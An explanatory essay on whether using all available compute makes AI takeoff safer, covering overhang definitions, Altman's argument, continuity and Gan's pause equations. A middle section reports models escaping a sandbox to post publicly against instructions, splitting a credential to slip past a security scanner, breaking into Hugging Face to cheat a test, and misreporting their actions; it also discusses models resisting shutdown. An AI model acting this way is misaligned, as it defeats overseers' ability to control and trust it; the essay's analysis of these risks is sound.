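# Takeoff speed and compute overhang: does using all available compute for training make AI takeoff safer?

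## What is the overhang argument, and what do its terms mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A compute overhang is computing power that exists, or that someone could quickly buy, but that no developer yet uses for the most capable AI. The overhang argument is that if spare computing power builds up, a developer who finally uses it can scale up abruptly, and capabilities may jump. Using computing power as it becomes available would leave little for such a jump, so AI would arrive more gradually and therefore more safely. Some people in the field conclude that developers should not hold back, and that attempts to slow AI down could make it more dangerous.

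In the early 2010s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others wrote about the worry that AI could suddenly fill idle hardware. The worry became part of the public strategy of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in February 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (Altman uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The worry came up again in 2026, as researchers and companies proposed rules that would pause or slow the most advanced AI.

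### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the chips that AI runs on, along with the data centres and electricity they need. People also use the word for the number of operations those chips perform, as when they compare the compute used to train two models.

Training builds or improves a model. Chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs get better. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write a program. A training run ends, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it takes more compute when more copies run at once.

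*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of AI regulation, divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. In what follows, research compute is the part used to develop better models. It covers experiments, final training runs, and AI systems that do research themselves. Those systems run on inference, so some inference counts as research compute.

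Gan cites a 2022 estimate that the compute used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or roughly quadrupled each year. Algorithms have also improved, so the same chip can do more. Forecasters therefore often refer to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. A developer with ten times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

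### Takeoff, timelines and continuity

Timelines are about how long it will be until takeoff begins. Takeoff speed is about how much calendar time passes between the capability level that marks the start of takeoff and the one that marks its end. People outside the field tend to confuse the two, but the overhang argument depends on the difference, because the argument is that takeoff should begin sooner so that it lasts longer.

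*How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, gives figures for both timelines and takeoff speed. Its takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. On timelines, the members' median estimates in August 2026 for reaching that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. On takeoff speed, a worked example has takeoff lasting 1.5 years at full speed and ending with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A policy can affect one more than the other. The group notes that restrictions that begin before the Automated Coder arrives mostly delay its arrival and lengthen takeoff by less.

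How fast a takeoff seems depends on where the measurement starts and ends. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60 percent chance within three years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than dominating the experts. In the model, the gap between superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A takeoff of 1.5 years is moderate on that scale. Later writers, including Paul Christiano, start measuring takeoff before AI matches humans in all areas, so they mean something different by "slow" than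 Bostrom did.

*Superintelligence 6*, a chapter-by-chapter discussion of Bostrom's book, explains why takeoff could be fast by treating growth in intelligence as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Takeoff accelerates if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion when the acceleration comes from AI improving AI algorithms, without more chips.

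Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if no system is far more capable than the one before it. Three hypothetical paths show the difference, using an invented capability scale on which takeoff starts at 1 and ends at 64, which is six doublings. On the first path, capability doubles every month, with a new model at each doubling. On the second, it rises from 1 to 2 over eighteen months, then a single new model raises it to 32, and the last doubling takes another eighteen months. On the third, it doubles every six months, with a new model at each doubling.

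| | Fast and continuous | Slow with one jump | Slow and continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 6 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Average time per doubling | 1 month | 6 months | 6 months |
| Largest step from one model to the next | 2 times | 16 times | 2 times |
| Time spent between levels 2 and 32 | 4 months | none | 24 months |

The fast path has no jumps and takes half a year. The path with a jump takes as long as the slow, continuous one and has the same average speed, but nobody on it works with a system at level 8 or 16. Anyone who has tested safety methods only on models at level 2 must next apply them to a model sixteen times as capable. Advocates of the overhang argument want the slow, continuous path in the right-hand column, and they hold that spare compute makes the other two more likely.

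### Four meanings of "compute overhang"

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers define the term in several ways and recommends that people avoid it or define it each time. When the writer asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, a plurality answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects that definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. Four other meanings are useful in the debate.

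The oldest kind of overhang is hardware that is already available when the right software arrives. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), imagine that chips keep getting better while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove very hard to find. When someone finally writes the software, there is already plenty of cheap computing power to run it. The AI can then copy itself onto so many existing machines that it soon outnumbers humanity, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Suppose the hardware for one human-level AI costs a million dollars in some year and halves in price every two years, while the software takes twenty years longer to arrive. Ten halvings bring the price below a thousand dollars, so a million dollars' worth of hardware can run 1,024 copies on the first day. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page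 from the forecasting group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before cheap hardware and the first powerful AI stays rare because it is expensive.

A second meaning of overhang is compute that accumulates while a rule restricts AI development. The rule may be a pause, which stops the development of more capable models for a time, or pacing, which slows it. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halts capability research for a year resumes with four times the compute it had when it stopped. The chips can stay in use during that time. Under the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project describes, companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. That compute still counts as overhang because the developer could switch the chips to building stronger models as soon as the rule lapses. The group sees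 this danger mainly in international agreements, which could last for years and end in a very fast takeoff if they dissolved.

Spare compute can also exist as money not yet spent on chips. *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes a definition close to this as the best candidate for a standard one: an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. By this definition, a company that trains on ten thousand chips and could afford a hundred thousand has an overhang, even if every existing chip is busy. Manufacturing capacity matters as much as money. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), writes that before ChatGPT the industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that manufacturers could switch this capacity to AI. By May 2026, Newman saw demand for AI computing growing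 faster than supply and less room for such switches.

The fourth meaning is the gap in efficiency between the first algorithm that works and the better ones that come later. This is a software overhang, although many writers call it a compute overhang. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, uses the phrase for a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did. Its example is a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that before AGI, the question is whether an insight within reach would let someone build it with less compute than the largest training runs could use. After AGI, the commenter says, the question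 is how much more intelligence a few rounds of AI-driven improvement could get from the compute used to build the first AGI.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. If AGI arrives next year, the overhang may be large in terms of unspent money, because developers could still buy many more chips than they own. But the overhang of hardware that has waited for software would be smaller than after another decade of cheaper chips. The commenter who distinguished between overhang before and after AGI thought that short timelines clearly imply a smaller overhang after AGI, and guessed that Altman might have meant that kind.

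The overhang argument depends on the pause backlog and the unspent money, since developers can reduce both by using or buying chips earlier. When the argument concerns how many AI copies could suddenly start running, it also depends on hardware that is available before the software to run on it. Using every chip does not remove a software overhang, which shrinks only as researchers find better algorithms, so anyone who makes the argument must assume that this overhang is small or that researchers reduce it gradually.

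### Altman's statement and its premises

*Planning for AGI and beyond* sorts possible futures into a two-by-two table by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He explained that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier. They also seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

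Altman did not define "compute overhang" or explain how an early start would reduce it. Elsewhere in OpenAI's statement, he wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and proposed releasing successively more powerful systems so that people and institutions can learn from each. He also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly.

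Hadshar and Lintz (2023), who had no tie to the company, gave the fullest reconstruction of the argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They set out the strongest case they could, aiming for a version that Altman would recognise, though they did not fully accept it themselves. They added the condition that Altman's slow takeoff also be continuous. They acknowledged that if two takeoffs were equally slow and continuous, the later one would be better, because it would leave more time beforehand and just as much time during takeoff. But the argument is that this choice is not available, because a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if it starts soon.

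They gave two kinds of reason for that. One is political. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories worked at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about risk, and Hadshar and Lintz thought such a group could agree to slow down more easily than the larger and more mixed field that might follow. The other reason is compute. With the political strand set aside, the overhang argument comes down to five premises:

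1. A gradual takeoff, slow and without large jumps, is safer than a sudden one.
2. Unused compute makes takeoff faster or less continuous.
3. Using compute now shrinks the stock of unused compute.
4. Better algorithms will not cause the jump anyway.
5. The time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

If all five hold, developers make takeoff safer by using compute as it becomes available, even though AGI then comes sooner.

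"Safer" in premise 1 covers two kinds of danger, which Gan distinguishes using Bostrom's terms. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use, so the total danger grows the longer the model stays in use. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained when a developer builds a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

Premise 2 describes the mechanism. A developer with access to four times as much compute as it is using can make its next project four times larger without waiting for new chips. A developer with little spare compute can progress only as fast as factories and power stations allow. Hadshar and Lintz write that an advance in computing technology, a sudden inflow of capital, or regulation could create a gap between the compute available and the compute in use. They also write that a moratorium on large training runs translates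 directly into a larger overhang.

Premise 3 can be stated exactly as a ratio. Let R be the compute a developer could reach at short notice and U the compute it already uses for its most capable AI. The developer can suddenly expand its use by at most a factor of R/U. If R is 100 and U is 25, that factor is 4, and if the developer raises U to 80, it falls to 1.25. Premise 3 includes the assumption that R does not rise along with U. If heavier use attracts enough investment to raise R to 320, the factor returns to 4.

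Premise 4 often goes unstated. Altman does not mention algorithms in his sentence about the safest box. Hadshar and Lintz do not list the premise as a step. They raise it only near the end of their post, among the points on which they expect people to disagree, where they ask how likely it is that some discontinuities in AI capabilities are unavoidable. But the argument depends on it. If a developer's chips are all busy (R/U = 1) and its researchers find a method that gets ten times as much out of each chip, its effective compute rises tenfold in the time it takes to install the new software, and no rule about using up hardware would have prevented that.

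The last premise concerns how much a month during takeoff is worth compared with a month before it. Suppose that using compute now makes takeoff start L months earlier and last G months longer. The trade is worthwhile if the G months gained during takeoff are worth more than the L months lost before it. For example, if L is 12 and G is 6, a month during takeoff must be worth more than two months before it. Hadshar and Lintz expected months during takeoff to be worth more for safety research, regulation and the public's adjustment to AI, because people would then have very powerful systems to study and respond to.

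### Train with it, run it, or do not pause

People who invoke the overhang argument recommend at least three different things, and a laboratory can follow one of them while it breaks another.

The most demanding recommendation is to use all available compute for training. Every chip is used to train the next model, so each model is about as large as existing hardware allows, and a much larger one can be trained only when more hardware exists. Hadshar and Lintz come close to this recommendation when they suggest that the leading laboratory in a race might do better to use up all of the available overhang, even though this would shorten timelines.

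Another version concerns inference. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes the argument in order to reject it. In this telling, AI should advance so early that the smartest systems need nearly all of the world's computing hardware just to run. No single breakthrough could then release thousands of powerful AIs at once, because there would be no machines to put them on. The page distinguishes the compute that builds an AI from the compute that runs it. (It also notes that Altman, after using the argument in 2023, went on to build far more computing hardware.)

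The mildest version of the overhang argument is only that developers should not pause, because a rule halting ordinary development would let a backlog build up and then be released suddenly when the rule ended. This version doesn't require any particular use of the chips.

A laboratory can follow one of these versions without following all of them. One that obeys a pause by devoting all of its compute to running AI for customers follows the inference version, but it goes against the other two because it trains nothing. A second puts every chip into a single training run. It satisfies the training version and has not paused, but it has no capacity left to run AI until the training ends. A third divides its compute like the laboratory in Gan's scenario, which at full speed gives half to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. This third laboratory has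 not paused, but it fully satisfies neither of the stricter versions.

Altman's own statement is closest to the mild version. He does not specify what share of compute should go to training, and he even accepts that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

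## Why would gradual growth be safer than a sudden jump?

The overhang argument supports developing AI sooner to make takeoff gradual, so it depends on a gradual takeoff being safer than a sudden one. Four mechanisms could make it safer. Laboratories can apply safety lessons from one model to a slightly stronger one, and they can use their current model to align and test the next. (Aligning a model means getting it to behave as its developers intend.) Governments can respond to what they have seen AI do, and society can adapt to each new ability and defend itself against it.

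### How small steps could make AI safer

Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes deletes files that users told it to keep. The developer looks for the cause, changes the training and adds a test. If the next model is only a little stronger and its training is similar, it will probably fail in similar ways, so the test will still catch the fault and the fix will probably still work. A model sixteen times as capable might pass the test and then do damage that no earlier model had the skill to do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme case of a single step from chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think such a step would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

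Gradual growth also makes safety less work, because a developer that can roughly predict what its next few models will do can prepare for those abilities and put off preparing for stronger ones. Shah and colleagues point out that less predictable improvements need wider safety margins, and that at some point it stops being practical for any company to guard against everything that might happen.

A model can also help make its successor safe. A developer that trusts model A fairly well can use it to write tests for a new model B, look for mistakes in B's answers and monitor what B does. Once B has passed, the developer can use B to check model C in the same way. Each checker is nearly as capable as the model it checks, so it can follow most of what that model does. After a large jump, A would have to judge work that it could not understand. Even with small steps, if A has a fault that nobody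 noticed, A may approve the same fault in B, and B may then approve it in C.

Governments tend to act on dangers they have already seen. In August 2026, amid concern over security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). If AI had gone from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in one step, lawmakers would have had no such incidents to learn from. They also need months or years to draft and pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.

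The rest of society adapts in a similar way. Once a model can find flaws in software, the software's owners can use it to find and fix them before a stronger model arrives. People also discover what a model can do by using it. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

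### OpenAI's case for learning from each model

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the company's safety strategy on these mechanisms. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In its view, developers facing a sudden jump can only practice for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

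The company cautioned that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It expected that it might someday have to keep a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also believed that more intelligent models could help align superintelligence, but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this.

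Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but rejected its account of GPT-2. Brundage was at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons at each one. In his view, the company was already practising iterative deployment, and its caution had nothing to do with expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone worried about a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

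This objection applies beyond GPT-2, because someone can believe that gradual progress is safer and still want developers to show that each step is safe before they take it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a good deal from what it had released before.

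A harsher reply, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, though it gives one author's view and not the institute's. It objects to the word "continuous", which forecasters typically use for progress that follows the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. But OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. Such a change would be fast even if the curve were smooth, and being able to predict it would not make it manageable.

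The MIRI author also points to OpenAI's own 2023 statement that alignment methods relying on human supervision would not scale to superintelligence. If so, some lessons from earlier systems would stop applying at a certain level of capability, even if every step up to it were small.

The MIRI author has the stronger argument about what "continuous" means. OpenAI wants to learn from each model and give society time to adapt. Continuity helps OpenAI learn because it keeps the steps between models small, but it does not guarantee society time to adapt.

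### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

Shah and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining continuity against the inputs to AI research. Their approximate continuity assumption is that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research and development effort, and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They assume nothing about how fast AI improves in calendar time, because they think AI systems may greatly speed up research.

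The assumption allows some surprises. A model may suddenly get better at a task, as long as it does not go from complete inability to reliable success in one step. Surprises must also be rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable expense, and each must be limited to a narrow ability. A model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still lack other skills needed for a complex, dangerous plan.

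The DeepMind researchers offer four claims in support:

1. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard on the same goal. The work divides into many smaller problems, and solving one of them usually leaves overall progress waiting on the rest.
2. Scores on broad collections of tasks have tended not to jump as developers scaled models up in the usual way.
3. Sudden gains on single tasks do happen, but fairly infrequently, and they almost never take a model from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one round of scaling.
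4. Specific theories about how a future jump might come about seem unlikely. The most convincing, in their view, is that some level of coherent reasoning could unlock many abilities at once.

They consider this evidence relatively robust, with some reservations. A large enough change in how AI is built could break the pattern and force them to rethink their whole approach. They also see a danger in new techniques for getting more out of existing models. If someone outside the laboratory discovered one, users of a model already on the market could suddenly gain abilities that had never passed a safety test.

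A little notation shows what the assumption covers. Let C be capability and I the inputs, so that C = f(I). The speed of progress in calendar time is then

dC/dt = f′(I) × dI/dt

where f′(I) is how much capability rises for each unit of input, and dI/dt is how fast the inputs grow. Approximate continuity rules out sudden jumps in f and leaves dI/dt free. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence for automated AI research. If AI systems reach expert level as machine-learning researchers, they see a significant chance of a large jump with respect to time. Their assumption would still hold, because the amount of research effort would have shot up as well. That input is already growing. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour.

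The more closely capability follows compute, the more reliably a sudden rise in compute produces a sudden rise in capability, so smooth scaling doesn't protect against an overhang. Suppose every doubling of compute adds ten points to a model's score on a general test. A developer that doubles its compute four times, training a new model each time, gets four steps of ten points. Another developer lets compute accumulate, then uses sixteen times as much for a single model and gets one step of forty points. Both developers are on trend relative to inputs, but the second has made a jump from one model to the next. The DeepMind strategy's summary of the assumption therefore adds that the inputs themselves must increase relatively gradually.

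### Ten small steps in one month

Suppose each new model is 20 percent more capable than the last on some invented scale, and a developer releases ten of them in thirty days. No single step is large, but capability grows that month by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the developer released the same ten models three months apart, the same growth would take two and a half years. The steps are identical on both schedules, so any difference in safety comes from how long the growth takes.

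On the fast schedule, developers can still apply some lessons from one model to the next. Automated tests that take a day fit into the three days between models, and tests written for one model should suit a successor that is 20 percent stronger. If the fourth model fails, the developer can stop there, which would be impossible if the whole sixfold increase came in a single model. But some faults appear only after weeks of use, when several successors are already running.

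When growth is fast, whether the current model can help check the next one depends on how much of the safety work AI can do alone. Say that checking one model takes 9,000 researcher-days. If a new model arrives every three months, a hundred people can do all of it. If one arrives every three days, they can do only 300 researcher-days of the work, and AI systems must do the other 8,700. Now suppose that a tenth of the work, 900 researcher-days, needs human judgment. That part takes the hundred people nine days, however fast the AI systems are, so they can check only about one in three new models. To keep up, they would have to cut the human part to about 3 percent of the work and trust the AI systems with the rest.

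New laws come too late on the fast schedule. If a legislature needs a year to respond to the first model, its law takes effect eleven months after the last one. On the slow schedule, the same law takes effect with more than half of the models still to come. On the fast schedule, only rules that already exist could make a difference, such as a fixed level of capability at which a developer must stop training.

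Society's defences fall behind in the same way. Suppose companies need a month to repair the software flaws a new model can exploit. On the slow schedule they finish two months before the next model appears, but on the fast schedule attackers may have the tenth model by the time companies have dealt with the first. AI models have improved at hacking quickly enough to make this a practical concern. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

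Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety work. If AI speeds it up as much as it speeds up capability research, a month like this one would look less abrupt when measured by the amount of thinking that goes into preparing for each model. This could keep the two mechanisms inside the laboratory working, as long as the developer assigns enough AI labour to safety. It would be much less help to parliaments, or to the many organisations that have to install a fix before it protects anyone.

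### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what the company learned from limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. While monitoring that use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which should have blocked outside access, and then posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions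 that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the whole credential never appeared in the code being scanned.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers rated the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and over the next several weeks it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

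OpenAI learned something from real use that its tests had not revealed, and applied it before more people got access. It could do so because access was limited, someone was watching, and it could still withdraw the model. The evidence that the fix worked is weaker, because OpenAI assessed its own safeguards, the set of replays was small, and a model may not attempt the same misconduct on a second run. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission but could not undo all of its effects, since other contestants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cited it.

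The case is also evidence against assuming that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Greater persistence had led to failures that tests for less persistent models did not cover. A company also doesn't automatically apply what it learns in one place everywhere else. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. The break-in therefore happened even though the ability was predictable.

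OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and its largest planned run was still on hold. On the fast schedule in the example above, four more models would have arrived during those two weeks. The company also had little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out hacking ability at the most dangerous level on its scale.

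Safety can get worse as capability improves, as it did with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In this case, OpenAI found the problem in tests before release and held the model back.

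### Objections to the premise

OpenAI could correct the long-running model's failures because it could still pause access to the model. A continuous path may still cross a point after which nobody can correct a failure, for example because the model can prevent its developer from shutting it down. Everything people have learned before that point comes from models they could stop. The MIRI response raises this problem for OpenAI's hope that AI will help solve alignment. It argues that to build an AI that can do so, the company must push towards a level of capability at which AI could also cause a global catastrophe, and that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or how far apart the two levels are.

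Defenders of gradual progress can answer that the last model before such a point would be almost as capable as the first one after it, and would probably show related faults while people could still correct them. Developers can also strengthen sandboxes and monitoring ahead of the abilities they foresee, as the DeepMind strategy recommends. This is a good reason to prefer small steps to a jump, which could carry a developer past the point without a near miss first, but it does not show that small steps are safe enough. A model might behave well only while it could not get away with misbehaving, in which case good behaviour in weaker models would be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. Warnings also help only if the developer stops when it sees them.

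Another objection is that gradual growth spreads powerful models more widely. A long takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, and they can study each release. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan in April 2026 that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American laboratories for long. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

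OpenAI's plan responds to the spread of hacking ability by giving trusted defenders wide access to the same tools. This approach suits software better than biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws can also help repair them, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon does not equally help everyone else survive it. A developer could avoid some of the spread by taking small steps in private, but then society would get no practice with the intermediate models. A sudden takeoff creates the opposite danger, because one developer could get so far ahead that no one else can restrain it.

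Gradual harm may also provoke no response at all. Someone who compares each of the ten models in the example only with the one before it sees a 20 percent improvement every time, and may never react to the sixfold total. People did respond in 2026, when OpenAI slowed down and lawmakers began to act, but they were reacting largely to escapes and break-ins, which are sudden and easy to see. A slow loss of human control without such incidents might not have prompted the same response.

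Limits that a developer fixes in advance are a better safeguard against this, because the developer compares each model with a set level, not with its predecessor. OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability worked this way, triggering extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. But such limits depend on the developer's willingness to act on uncertain evidence. If a company waits for overwhelming proof of imminent danger, as Brundage feared OpenAI would, a series of small steps may never provide it.

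## How much faster does progress run when compute has piled up?

Premise 2 of the overhang argument is that idle compute makes takeoff faster or less continuous. In recent models that quantify the effect on speed, a developer that waits a year and then uses all its compute progresses faster than it otherwise would, but the speedup is much smaller than the growth in its compute. Whether the developer could have avoided the speedup by spending earlier depends on how close spending is to its limit when takeoff begins.

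### Gan's equation

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that dominates top human experts. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is the capability of the laboratory's best model and t is time in months, so dF/dt is the capability gained per month. K is all the compute the laboratory has, and x is the share it gives to research on more capable models. The exponent ε, the research elasticity, sets how strongly research speed responds to compute. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises with F because stronger models are better at AI research.

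Gan sets ε at 1/2, so research speed grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute makes research ten times as fast. K doubles every six months, x is 1/2, and φ rises tenfold between the start and the end. Gan chooses the overall speed so that takeoff lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example.

On the first day, capability is rising by about 1.2 percent of the scale per month. Eighteen months later, it is rising by about 35 percent of the scale per month, because an eightfold increase in compute has made research 2.8 times as fast and better models have sped it up by a further factor of ten. The laboratory takes 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months to cover the second.

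The 18 months is a forecaster's judgment and Gan assumes the values of ε and φ, so none of these inputs is measured. The equation is still useful for estimating how much a backlog matters if the assumptions are roughly right, and how the answer changes if they are not.

### A twelve-month pause

In the following calculation from Gan's model, the laboratory stops capability research for 12 months just as takeoff begins, then resumes it with half of its compute, as before.

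Since φ depends only on capability, getting from 0 to 1 takes the same total amount of research on any schedule. Let one unit be a month of research at the first day's compute. Without a pause, the research effort that compute supports doubles every 12 months, so over 18 months it adds up to

(12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7 units

During the pause, compute grows fourfold, so research restarts at twice its original speed. If the rest of takeoff then lasts T months,

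2 × (12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7 units

which gives T ≈ 11.2. Takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, and it ends in month 23.2, only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The backlog has recovered more than half of the lost year.

A laboratory that resumes after a pause with twice the research speed needs more than 9 months to do the work that would take 18 months without a pause. This is because a laboratory that never pauses also gets faster as its compute grows, and does much of its work in the final months, when it has the most chips. The paused laboratory starts with more chips but finishes sooner, so its compute has less time to grow.

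The 11.2-month figure excludes the pause. If the laboratory stops just after reaching the Automated Coder, takeoff lasts 23.2 months, which is longer than the 18 months, although nothing advances for the first twelve. If it stops just before reaching that milestone, the idle year counts towards timelines and takeoff lasts only 11.2 months. The events are almost identical, so anyone who compares takeoff speeds with and without a pause has to specify whether the pause comes before or after the milestone.

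Longer pauses shorten the rest of takeoff much more. After a two-year pause, compute is 16 times larger and the rest of takeoff lasts 6.5 months. After five years, compute is about a thousand times larger, research runs 32 times as fast, and takeoff is over in about a month. The five-year figure assumes that companies keep doubling their compute every six months while nobody is allowed to build a better model with it, which is doubtful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, also assumes that installed compute grows whatever the laboratory does. If a one-year pause discouraged investors so much that compute only doubled, the rest of takeoff would last 14.4 months.

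The length of takeoff after the one-year pause also depends on the elasticity. If the undisturbed takeoff lasts 18 months, takeoff after the pause would last 8.8 months if research speed rose in full proportion to compute (ε = 1), and 13.6 months with ε = 1/4. The shape of φ doesn't affect any of these totals, as long as the undisturbed takeoff has the same length. A slower takeoff gives the backlog of compute more time to make up for the pause. When the undisturbed takeoff in Gan's model lasts 36 months, a laboratory that pauses for a year at the start finishes only two months later than it would have without the pause.

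### Using the backlog without speeding up

A laboratory with four times the compute does not have to go faster. Gan shows that it can repeat the original path exactly by giving research a smaller share:

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The right side is the research compute of a laboratory that never paused, u months after it began, where x₀ is its usual research share. The left side is the research compute of a laboratory that starts τ months late and shrinks that share by exactly as much as compute has grown in the meantime, where G is the growth rate of compute. The two sides are equal at every stage, so the late laboratory reaches each capability level exactly τ months after the other one. Gan calls this the replay identity.

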